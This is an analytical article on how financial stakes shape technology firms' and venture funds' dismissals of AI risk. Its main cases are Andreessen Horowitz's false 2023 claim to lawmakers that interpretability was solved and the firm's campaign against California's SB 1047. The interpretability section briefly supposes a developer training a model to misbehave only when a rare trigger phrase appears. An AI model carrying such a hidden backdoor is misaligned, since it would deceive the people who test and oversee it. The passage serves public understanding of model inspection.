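# Commercial interests behind dismissals of AI risk by technology firms and venture funds

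## Who gains from light regulation, and how a stake can shape a claim about risk

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers in the United States and elsewhere proposed a series of rules for artificial intelligence. The rules were meant to address harms ranging from fraud and cyberattacks to engineered diseases and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Some of the best-known opponents of these rules replied that the dangers were imaginary, small, or already under control. Many of those opponents own shares in AI companies, manage funds that invest in them, or sell the chips they run on, and critics have concluded that their financial interests explain their opinions. That inference is hard to check, because people with no money in AI hold some of the same opinions, and companies that warn about AI also have products to sell.

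A *dismissive claim* is a public statement that an AI risk is unreal, negligible, already solved or too speculative to act on. Opposing a law doesn't by itself count as one, since someone can think a bill is badly drafted and still believe the danger it addresses is real. A *stake* is money, equity, sales or a job whose value depends on how governments regulate AI.

Some of the disputes depend on how the technology works. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weights model*. Users can reach a *closed model* only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Engineers can see a model's inputs and outputs but often cannot explain the reasoning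 in between. A system like this is called a *black box*. *Interpretability* research tries to explain what happens inside.

### What each kind of company earns, and what a rule would cost it

A venture fund takes money from outside investors, buys shares in young companies and sells the shares some years later. Its managers, the general partners, earn a yearly fee and a share of the profits, called carried interest or carry. The typical venture fund charges 2% a year and keeps 20% of profits, according to *Fund Economics Report 2025* (Shad and Dowd, 2025), which drew on some 2,000 private funds that use the administration firm Carta. The managers put in little of their own money, a median of 1.5% at venture funds larger than $250 million. Carry is often their main source of long-term wealth, according to Carta's guide *Carried interest*.

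If a $1 billion fund sells its holdings for $3 billion, the profit is $2 billion and the partners' 20% share is $400 million. If a new rule made the same holdings worth 10% less, they would sell for $2.7 billion, the profit would fall to $1.7 billion, and the partners would receive $340 million.

A 10% fall in value costs the partners $60 million, or 15% of their carry, because they share only in the gain above the original $1 billion. The outside investors bear the other $240 million. Partners in a mediocre fund lose a larger share of their carry. If its holdings would have sold for $1.25 billion, the partners would have received $50 million, and the same 10% fall halves that. A fund that has already lost money pays no carry with or without the rule. The example leaves out the partners' own investment and the yearly fee, which is about $20 million at the median rate and doesn't depend on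 the rule. It also leaves out the timing of payments, which matters because the rules on when managers take their money often amount to an interest-free loan from their investors (Litvak 2009, *Venture Capital Limited Partnership Agreements*).

Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian venture firm usually called a16z, raised a $1.1 billion fund for AI infrastructure in August 2026, according to *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (Deutscher, 2026). In January of that year, its co-founder Horowitz (2026) announced more than $15 billion in new funds in *Why Are We Here?* and said the firm had raised over 18% of all American venture money in 2025.

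Developers of open-weights models have a more unusual business, since they give away the thing that cost most to make. They earn money by running the model for customers who would rather not run it themselves, by selling support or custom versions, or by selling other products that cheap AI makes more valuable. They are particularly exposed to rules that assume a developer can control a model after release. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) lists several such rules. Ramaswamy and Perault write for a16z, which invests in companies that build on open models, but the problems they describe are real. A law that makes developers liable for what strangers do with a model would hold them responsible for acts they cannot see. Developers cannot meet a duty to revoke licences, because open-source licences are irrevocable. SB 1047, a California bill that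 the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safeguards against misuse and modification of a model, but the ability to modify a model is what open developers offer.

Defenders of open release usually argue from *marginal risk*, the danger a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. They say that releasing a model's weights adds little danger if a criminal could get the same help from a closed model or a library book. Whether the argument holds depends on the model and the crime, and the answer can change as models improve.

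Closed-model developers charge subscriptions and usage fees. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A company with commitments that large would be hurt if a regulator delayed a release by some months, and hurt more if a government ordered a model off the market.

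An AI developer can also gain from regulation. *Regulatory capture* means that regulated firms bend rules or regulators to their own advantage, and a rich developer may welcome a costly safety rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Anthropic is among the companies that can be suspected of this motive. It has been pressing American states for tougher laws, and its head of state and local government relations told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems. But this position also has drawbacks for Anthropic, which warned in its share prospectus that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

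Chip makers depend on selling in volume. Nvidia, the largest, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, of which $107.6 billion, about 93%, came from data centres. Anything that slows the building of data centres or the training of large models would cut into those sales. Export controls reduce sales directly. In 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed to satisfy earlier export rules for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The company also has a growing financial stake in its customers. It put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in its 2026 financial year, mostly to back young AI businesses, according to Game Industry Library's summary of the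 annual report.

Cloud firms buy chips in bulk and rent out the computing power. Nvidia's sales to the largest of them came to $60.1 billion in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A general limit on training would leave these firms with idle machines, but a rule that hurts one developer may not affect them. Amazon, for example, builds its own models but also sells access to competing ones through its Bedrock service, and an industry analyst told Fortune (2026) that it would lose little if the leading developer ran into trouble. AI companies therefore do not all have the same stake in light regulation, because each company's interest depends on the rule and on which other companies it would affect.

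### A firm's own statement of its interest

Outsiders usually have to infer what a company stands to gain from a policy, but a16z has published its own account. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policies the "#1 threat" to technology startups, or "Little Tech". Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support politicians who help startups and oppose those who do not, regardless of party or any other issue. They argued that regulatory capture leads to monopoly, because large companies get governments to adopt rules that keep new companies out.

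In 2025, Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, tied this to the fund model in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose network a16z had recently bought. He was discussing bills that would require safety plans from only a few frontier developers. Supporters present this narrow scope as a concession to startups. Perault said it was what the firm feared most, because a law written for five or ten companies would help ensure there were only ever five or ten, and "we can't invest in startups to grow". He also objected to thresholds based on training cost, since a startup at the frontier would cross them before it had much income, and preferred thresholds based on revenue.

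The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, replied that the frontier was already concentrated. When he asks people to name the top developers, they never list more than ten. If Labenz is right, the rules Perault fears would mostly reflect concentration that the price of computing had already caused, but if Perault is right, they would entrench it. Their dispute is about who pays for a rule and who can compete afterwards, and it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. *The Little Tech Agenda* is good evidence of a commercial stake, but it does not itself dismiss AI risk.

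Critics doubt that the firm's interest is as small as the name suggests. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, pointed out that Andreessen had sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, described 18 of a16z's investments and argued that many had broken the law or exploited gaps in consumer protection. This survey shows that some of the firm's money depends on rules staying loose in areas far from frontier AI. However, it was published by the Midas Project, a campaign group that is a party to the dispute, and the investments were chosen for their notoriety, so they may not be typical of a16z's companies. Johnston also noted that the firm had helped to launch a $100 million *super PAC*, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not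 coordinate with candidates.

### A private loss and a shared risk

The partners in the illustrative fund would notice the loss of their $60 million. The harm that a rule might prevent would fall on a different and much larger group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rule removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected saving is $1 billion, more than three times what the fund and its investors lose, but spread over eight billion people it is only about twelve cents each. A partner who counted only personal gains and losses would oppose the rule even with an accurate view of the risk.

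Companies face a similar asymmetry, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. Victims would bear the losses beyond that point. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the same document contained little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because a prospectus exists to inform people who may buy the shares. But more generally, the law requires companies to work out their own exposure in detail and much less often requires them to work out the public's.

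Perault replied that an a16z fund lasts ten years, and that the firm would not earn its returns if AI products did visible harm and the market collapsed. He said the firm therefore wants government to punish harmful uses of AI while leaving development alone. This is a fair point about fraud, unsafe products and anything else that would put customers off within a decade. It is weaker for harms to people who are not customers, and for very large harms that are unlikely in any one fund's lifetime. Labenz made the related objection that punishment after the fact is inadequate for some harms. His example was a fine for a laboratory leak, if one had caused a pandemic that killed more than ten million people.

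The asymmetry weakens when the risk is human extinction. Investors would die too, and no share of a fund's profits would make up for that. It would be strange for someone who privately believes in this risk to deny it only for money, unless they also think their words won't affect the outcome. Cynicism is thus a more natural explanation for claims about moderate harms to other people than for claims about extinction.

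### Four ways a stake and a claim can go together

Suppose an investor tells a legislature that a certain AI risk is negligible, and would lose money if the legislature thought otherwise. This can happen in at least four ways.

*Motivated reasoning* means sincerely reaching the conclusion that suits one's interests or wishes. An investor who reasons this way believes what they say, but looks harder for flaws in unwelcome studies than in welcome ones. They would say the same thing to a friend, so consistency in private does not rule out motivated reasoning. A better sign of it is a view that changes when the investor's stake changes, without new evidence.

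A *strategic statement* is one that serves the speaker's interest whether or not the speaker believes it. The best evidence of one is a mismatch between audiences, such as when a speaker calls a risk fanciful in front of lawmakers but treats it as serious in an internal memo. Enthusiasm in front of investors is not enough, because someone can believe that AI will be both very useful and safe. In *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, for example, a16z's George and Raghuram (2026) wrote that they saw "no upper bound" on the demand for turning computing power into business results. This committed them to the view that AI will be very useful, so they could not then plausibly argue that it is too weak to do much damage.

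Those who warn of danger can slant their statements too. Nolan thought Anthropic's prospectus contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures of any company going public. But Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, read the same document and thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to look like a normal company.

*Selection* works without anyone changing their mind. People who doubt that AI is dangerous are more willing to invest in it, or to work for those who do. Imagine a thousand people, half of them worried about AI and half not. If one in ten of the unworried and one in fifty of the worried go into AI investment, the profession ends up with fifty doubters and ten worriers. Five in six AI investors then dismiss the risk, and they do so honestly, since they held that view before they made any money from it. Hiring has the same effect. Perault worked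 on policy at Facebook and directed a university centre on technology policy before a16z employed him, and a firm that wants light regulation will naturally look for people who already favour it. (His career does not show what he thought about AI risk beforehand.) Selection gives little reason to suspect any one speaker of bias, but it makes agreement among investors weak evidence that they are right.

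The fourth possibility is *coincidence*, where the claim is right and also happens to be profitable. A possible example from June 2026 involves Anthropic, a company better known for its warnings. The US government had flagged Anthropic models as dangerous because of a security flaw. Fortune reported that Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and argued that rival models could find the same ones without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic had revenue at stake when it made this marginal-risk argument. Dozens of security executives then signed a letter that took much the same view. Some of their firms may rely on such models, so they were not perfectly neutral, but their support makes it harder to attribute the claim to Anthropic's interest alone.

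More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. Someone may enter the business because they doubt the risk, become more confident in that view as their shares rise, exaggerate it slightly at a Senate hearing, and still be right that the risk is low.

### Five questions for each case

Nobody can observe a speaker's motives directly, but the public record can make some explanations more likely than others. Five questions are the most useful for judging between them.

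1. **What exactly did the speaker claim?** "This bill would hurt startups" and "this risk does not exist" need different evidence, and critics often quote the first as though it were the second.

2. **What did the speaker stand to gain?** The stake has to connect to the claim. A chip maker has a great deal riding on export rules and rather less on labels for AI-generated pictures. Some claims run the other way: a *statement against interest* costs the speaker something if people believe it, and for that reason usually deserves more trust. Anthropic's warnings to investors look like an example, though companies also disclose risks to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

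3. **Was the claim true, or well argued, at the time?** A stake cannot make a sound argument unsound. The fair standard is what an informed person could have known on the day, which protects a speaker from hindsight but gives no cover to someone who ignored evidence already in print.

4. **Did the view come before the stake, or change with it?** A view that long predates the investment points to selection. One that turns around soon after the business does points to motivated reasoning or strategy, unless new evidence arrived at the same moment.

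5. **Do people without the stake say the same?** If independent researchers reach the same conclusion by their own route, coincidence becomes a serious candidate. Agreement counts for less when the supposedly independent people take funding from the same companies. How far to discount a claim when nobody disinterested supports it is a question for probability theory.

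## Andreessen Horowitz's claim to lawmakers that interpretability was solved

In the autumn of 2023, a16z told lawmakers in the United States and Britain that the AI industry had solved the black-box problem. The claim was false, as one of the firm's partners later conceded. It can be checked because it was about what researchers could already do, whereas most disputes about AI risk involve forecasts that nobody can check yet.

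### Four documents and two wordings

The earliest known version of the claim is in a written statement that Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, gave to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum on 24 October 2023. The forum was a series of nine round-table meetings where senators listened to invited experts. Senator Todd Young, who helped to organise it, said in *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (Casado, 2024) that the meetings had no cameras and that people spoke candidly. His interviewer was Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had attended one of the meetings.

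Six days after Andreessen's statement, President Biden signed an executive order that required some AI companies to report to the government. Casado said this would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, and a16z sent Biden a letter of concern within ten days of the order. Stars and Stripes (2023) named several signers, including Arthur Mensch of the French open-weights model developer Mistral, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, who had called AI regulation "a terrible idea".

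Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, also signed the letter, as did the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website *If Anyone Builds It*, lists their names and quotes the letter's sentence on black boxes. The website accompanies a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so it is not a neutral source.

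In Britain, a House of Lords committee was studying large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It had asked for evidence between July and September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Andreessen Horowitz sent its evidence later, after the letter to Biden, and repeated the letter's sentence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also write that Casado made the claim to the Senate, and his written statement for a forum session on "doomsday scenarios" supports them. The statement, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (Casado, 2023), repeats Andreessen's sentence word for word. Nobody filmed the session, so it is unknown whether he also said it aloud. The firm therefore made the claim in at least four documents.

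| Document | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's statement to the Senate forum | 24 October 2023 | "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" |
| Letter to President Biden | Early November 2023 | "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" |
| Casado's statement to the Senate forum | 6 December 2023 | Same as Andreessen's |
| Evidence to the House of Lords | After the Biden letter, before the committee's report of February 2024 | Same as the letter's |

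The two wordings have the same meaning but few words in common. In the letter, "proponents" of safety guidelines became "advocates", "reasoning" became "logic", "industry" became "sector" and "solved" became "resolved". Somebody evidently reworded the sentence phrase by phrase. Other parts of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* show the same kind of editing. Casado's statement has a passage on America as a "technological beacon", and the British evidence has the same passage about the UK.

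### From open code to no rules

Casado used the sentence to argue against restricting open-source AI, in a paragraph on security. He admitted that publishing code might look dangerous, since attackers can read it too, but argued that public scrutiny makes software safe. He compared it to peer review, with thousands or even millions of people checking each line, and warned that flaws in closed systems can stay hidden for a long time. He wrote that this kind of scrutiny "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary".

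A well-briefed senator could have objected that an AI model isn't like other software, because even its developers cannot read its reasoning. Casado answered that objection in his sentence on black boxes. He conceded that advocates of safety rules often raise the problem, but said that the industry had solved it and that this ensured "the integrity of open source code models". If the problem is unsolved, his argument about many readers applies only to the ordinary software around a model, not to the model itself.

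The argument would have had a gap even if the claim had been true. If developers could explain what their models were doing, a rule requiring them to do so would be easy to obey, and regulators would have a reliable way to check for danger. This could be a reason for lighter rules, but equally a reason to make inspection compulsory.

Casado gave no source for the claim, so it did not meet the standard he set in the same statement. He asked there for "factual, data-driven analysis" and complained that people who warn of human extinction offer "minimal or no data".

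The claim fit the firm's financial interests. In a later submission to the US government, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), Andreessen Horowitz described itself as "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers". A requirement to show that a model was safe before releasing its weights would have been a heavy burden on those companies.

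### Why nobody can read weights like code

Suppose that a bank's loan program refuses everyone from certain postcodes. Somewhere in the source code there are instructions that do this, and a competent reviewer who reaches them will understand them. Now suppose that the bank trains a model on its past decisions instead. The model may learn to treat those postcodes in the same way, but no line of code contains the rule. The model consists of units called neurons, and a typical neuron does only this:

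output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the neuron's inputs, the w's are its weights, b is another trained number, and g is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. Anyone can look up this formula, and anyone who downloads an open-weights model can also look up the w's. But the effect of a postcode on the bank's decision depends on very many of these sums, each feeding into others, and the same weights are used in many other decisions. Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small open-weights model from Meta, has about eight billion weights. A person who read one every second would need about 250 years to finish and would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves.

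Developers of open models also publish ordinary code, which loads the weights and does the arithmetic. Programmers can check that code for security flaws, and Casado's argument works well for it. However, the same code can run a harmless model or a dangerous one, because the difference is in the weights. Three DLA Piper lawyers made a similar point in SCL's *Who's been regulating my AI?* (2024), a commentary on the Lords committee's report. They suggested that open models may be less transparent than they look, because publishing a model's parameters (another name for its weights) doesn't explain its decisions. They also noted that a release has no "undo" option. When programmers publish a fix for a flaw in ordinary open-source software, most users want it. A developer can publish corrected weights too, but anyone who prefers the flawed model can keep it.

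In the same documents, a16z made part of a better argument for openness. Casado wrote that academics who cannot afford to build large models would be shut out of research without open ones. This is especially true of interpretability research, which requires access to the numbers inside a model. Outsiders can also test an open model as often as they like and publish what they find. Openness helps these testers, although a developer could train a model to misbehave only when a rare phrase appears, and they would be unlikely to find the phrase by chance. In July 2026 a16z signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint letter from technology companies. The passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted makes only this more modest case, that open weights let many people examine a model's behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

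### What interpretability could do in late 2023

Neither version of the sentence identifies the "recent advances". The most likely candidate is a result that Anthropic published in October 2023, the same month as Andreessen's statement.

When a model processes a word, each of its neurons produces a number, called an activation. Researchers had long hoped to understand models by working out what each neuron responds to, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation was that a model has more concepts to keep track of than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Anthropic's researchers tried to recover these patterns with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second and simpler network that they trained on the activations of the first. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

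f = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c

where W, b, D and c are trained numbers, f is a longer list of "features", and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term grows when the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The right-hand term, weighted by the constant λ, grows when many features are active at once. The autoencoder therefore has to represent each set of activations accurately with only a few features. People can then read the texts that activate a feature and label it, for example as "Arabic script" or "legal language".

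The method produced many features that people could label. However, Anthropic had applied it to a small model with a single layer, while GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, has 96. The researchers did not yet know whether the method would work on a model of commercial size. The method also identified what a model represents, but not how the model uses those representations to reach an answer. Other researchers had traced how small models carry out a few narrow tasks. Nobody could explain why a commercial chatbot had given a particular answer, let alone certify that the chatbot contained nothing dangerous.

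An informed person could therefore have known in October 2023 that the claim was false. Andreessen Horowitz could defensibly have written that researchers had made promising progress on very small models, but that would have given lawmakers no reason to stop worrying about black boxes.

### Progress since 2023

In May 2024 Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Its researchers found features for famous people, cities, bias, deception and security flaws in code. They could change how the model behaved by turning features up or down. They warned against reading much into the existence of a feature for deception, since a model can represent lying without telling lies.

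Later in 2024 the research laboratory Transluce came closer to explaining a model's behaviour. Several models had been answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers recorded which kinds of text most activated each part of a small Llama model, and trained another AI to summarise those records in English. They then asked the Llama model to compare the two numbers. Some of the parts that became most active normally responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 as a date or verse number. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

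Yudkowsky saw the demonstration and applauded, but pointed out that anyone could have fixed the same mistake in a five-line program without any research. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, he and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be. The wide range suggests a rough guess, and both men have argued for years that AI is dangerously hard to understand. But researchers with other views have also called the problem unsolved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews at length what the field still could not do. Its contributors included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies whose advances a16z might have had in mind.

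Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, still spoke of "mysterious black boxes" in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He thought interpretability had already proved useful, but that the hope of fully understanding a model had not worked out, and he did not expect it to provide the firm guarantees some people want. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that finding out how models think is of "overriding importance". His company sells closed models and presents itself as careful, so he has reasons to stress the problem, but it is also awkward for any company to tell customers that it doesn't fully understand its own product.

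Even a reliable label for every neuron in a model would not make a16z's claim true. A model's answer comes from many neurons acting together, so labels for individual neurons would not be enough to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

### Admissions without a correction

The claim drew little attention at first outside the circle of people who follow AI safety. Alexander (2024), in *Links For February 2024*, told the many readers of his blog that no AI researcher would support it. Either a16z did not understand the basics of a field it was investing in, he wrote, or it was committing perjury. ("Perjury" is too strong, since it normally requires an oath, and parliamentary committees seldom ask for one.)

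Nanda was harsher. He said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Nanda works for a company that competes with some of a16z's investments, and his field attracts more money if people think its main problem is still unsolved. But he would also have had a lot to gain from announcing that his field had succeeded.

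When critics pressed Casado, he acknowledged that the claim wasn't true. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter, and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Both men had an interest in defending the claim, since Casado's firm had put its name to it and Carmack runs a company that hopes to build human-level AI. Their admissions are therefore stronger evidence that it was false than critics' objections are.

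Yudkowsky and Soares write that, as far as they know, neither a16z nor any signer has contacted the American or British government to correct the claim. This is weak evidence on its own, because a firm can send a private letter without telling its critics. But the copy of Casado's statement on Senator Schumer's website still includes the claim, with no note correcting it. The firm also had good opportunities to withdraw the claim when it later wrote to officials, including in a letter opposing California's SB 1047.

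It is harder to say whether the claim did any damage. Young told Casado in March 2024 that his colleagues had come away from the forums wanting "a light touch approach". The Lords committee advised against laws aimed specifically at large language models for now, and did not want the government to hold back developers of low-risk open models. Both outcomes suited a16z. But the committee, as the DLA Piper lawyers summarised it, reasoned that the technology was young and uncertain and that early laws might accidentally hamper innovation. Neither reason depends on believing that interpretability is solved. Young also thought that a few of the doomsday scenarios might be real and that the country should hedge against them, so a16z had not persuaded him that the danger was imaginary.

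### Deceit, carelessness or bad information

Some critics concluded that a16z had lied. The firm employs technically skilled people. Casado had worked on supercomputers in the weapons programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and in his interview with Young he wondered whether people who worried about AI suffered from "a lack of literacy". LeCun is one of the best-known machine-learning researchers in the world, so ignorance is a particularly poor excuse in his case. He has long dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, but that view is compatible with knowing that models are black boxes. The firm also repeated the claim, which makes an accidental error unlikely.

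But the claim would have been a strange lie to choose, because any specialist could easily refute it, the documents were public or soon would be, and the firm had other arguments for open models that did not depend on it. A careful liar would have exaggerated the progress without calling the problem "solved". Casado's concession also counts somewhat against deceit, since people who lie on purpose often defend the lie. No email or draft has come to light in which anyone at a16z admitted knowing beforehand that the claim was false, so the charge of lying rests mostly on the idea that they must have known.

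Others put part of the blame on the AI laboratories. After Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, one safety researcher complained that the company oversold its interpretability work, and suggested this publicity had led to a16z's claim. Anthropic tends to announce a breakthrough first and mention the remaining problems afterwards, and a busy reader may remember only the breakthrough. Other researchers blamed a16z for the error, objecting that Anthropic had never come close to saying the problem was solved and had been open about how much remained to be done. The critic agreed that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about the limits, but still thought it worth asking where outsiders had got the idea. Another participant thought laboratories should write defensively to make their work harder for lobbyists to misuse.

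All of a16z's documents came before the results on Claude 3 Sonnet, so those results cannot have misled anyone at the firm. Only the October 2023 work could have, and it concerned a model with one layer. Someone who had read only headlines about that work might have got the wrong impression, so publicity may explain how the idea reached the firm. But nobody there checked it, and a venture firm that invests in the companies concerned can reasonably be expected to read past the headlines or call a researcher before informing the Senate on a technical question.

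Carelessness fits most of the evidence. Carmack said he hadn't proofread what he signed. The passages repeated across the documents suggest that a few people wrote a text and others reused it. Somebody edited the sentence for the letter to Biden, but changing "solved" to "resolved" takes no knowledge of AI.

The mistake was careless but not random, because it helped the firm's case where that case was weakest. If a draft had contained an equally bad error that hurt the firm's case, such as a claim that nobody would ever find a flaw in an open model, one of the firm's partners would probably have noticed before it reached the White House. Overlooking an error because it helps the firm would be motivated reasoning rather than deceit. It can shade into making a strategic statement if those involved suspected that the sentence was too good to be true and preferred not to find out.

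Carelessness is a much weaker explanation for the firm's later failure to correct the claim. Once Casado had acknowledged that the claim was untrue, at least one partner knew that the firm had given false information to a Senate forum, a president and a committee of the House of Lords. The firm could have corrected it with a short letter to each.

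## The campaign against California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Venture investors, most prominently a16z, led the campaign against it. Most of the firm's claims about SB 1047 concerned the bill's public text, so they are easier to check than its earlier claim about black boxes, which concerned the state of a science.

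### What the bill required

Legislators amended the bill many times. From 3 July until the middle of August, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that much training, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.

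A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing covered model (training it further on new data), but only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The bill excluded harms from information that people could find elsewhere, so it already made some allowance for marginal risk.

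Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that described how the model would be tested. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and add reasonable safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Every year a senior officer had to certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. From 2028, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor.

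California's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. The penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. A court could also order a developer to shut down or delete a model, but only if the model had done harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

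### Wiener's accusation and the firm's reply

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and opposition intensified in June. Y Combinator, which trains and funds early-stage startups, organised a letter from founders. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Andreessen Horowitz launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives.

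Wiener answered both firms in an open letter on 1 July, accusing them of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements", as Fortune (2024) reported. He told the magazine that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is". He wrote that nobody could go to prison for an honest mistake, because perjury means knowingly lying under oath. He said that the bill did not apply to startups, since it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Victims of AI could already sue developers for harm under ordinary tort law, and he described the liability in his bill as much narrower. The shutdown rule applied only to models that a developer still controlled. Companies could not escape the bill by moving to Texas or Florida, because it covered anyone doing business in California. He said that the large laboratories had already promised the White House to do the kind of testing the bill required,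 and complained that neither firm had offered a realistic alternative.

Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, replied on 2 August in a fourteen-page letter. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disclosed that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. Ramaswamy presented these figures as evidence of expertise, but they also roughly indicate the firm's stake in AI, though the capital figure overstates it because the firm invests in other industries too.

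### Startups and fine-tuned copies

Ramaswamy called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than that on training. He cited several startups that had raised well over $100 million from investors. But the bill counted only the cost of computing for one model, while a startup's funding also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and running the product for customers.

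He also wrote that at least three existing models (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4) exceeded the computing threshold, up from none 16 months earlier. However, he used the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. Their developers had trained all three from scratch, for which the threshold was 10²⁶, and none reached it.

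The letter then predicted that the bill would soon cover many startups because computing power grows quickly. Ramaswamy compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. Those controls depended on computing power alone, but SB 1047 also had a price condition, so cheaper computing would have taken models out of its scope. If prices halved, a training run of 10²⁶ operations that used to cost $100 million would cost $50 million and no longer be covered.

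His argument works better for fine-tuning, because the bill left a gap there by setting no price condition. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, reaching the fine-tuning threshold would cost $30 million. If prices halved every two years, that would fall to $7.5 million after four years, which a well-funded startup could afford. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could also have lowered the threshold.

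But Ramaswamy went much further. He falsely wrote that anyone who had access to a covered model and modified it "in any way will be subject to the law". He was relying on the definition of a "covered model derivative", which included copies with the slightest changes, but the bill's duties fell on a "developer", defined as someone who trains a covered model or fine-tunes one beyond the threshold. A startup that adapted a covered model with a few thousand dollars of computing had no duties under the bill. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, also concluded that the firm had misconstrued this definition. Ramaswamy cited five other definitions from the same section of the bill, so it is hard to believe that nobody at the firm had read the one for "developer".

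Wiener was also partly wrong about startups. Elon Musk's xAI was little more than a year old and already building frontier models. A few companies like it could have crossed the threshold while they were still startups. But most of the founders who signed letters against the bill had no prospect of spending $100 million on a single model.

### The threat of prison

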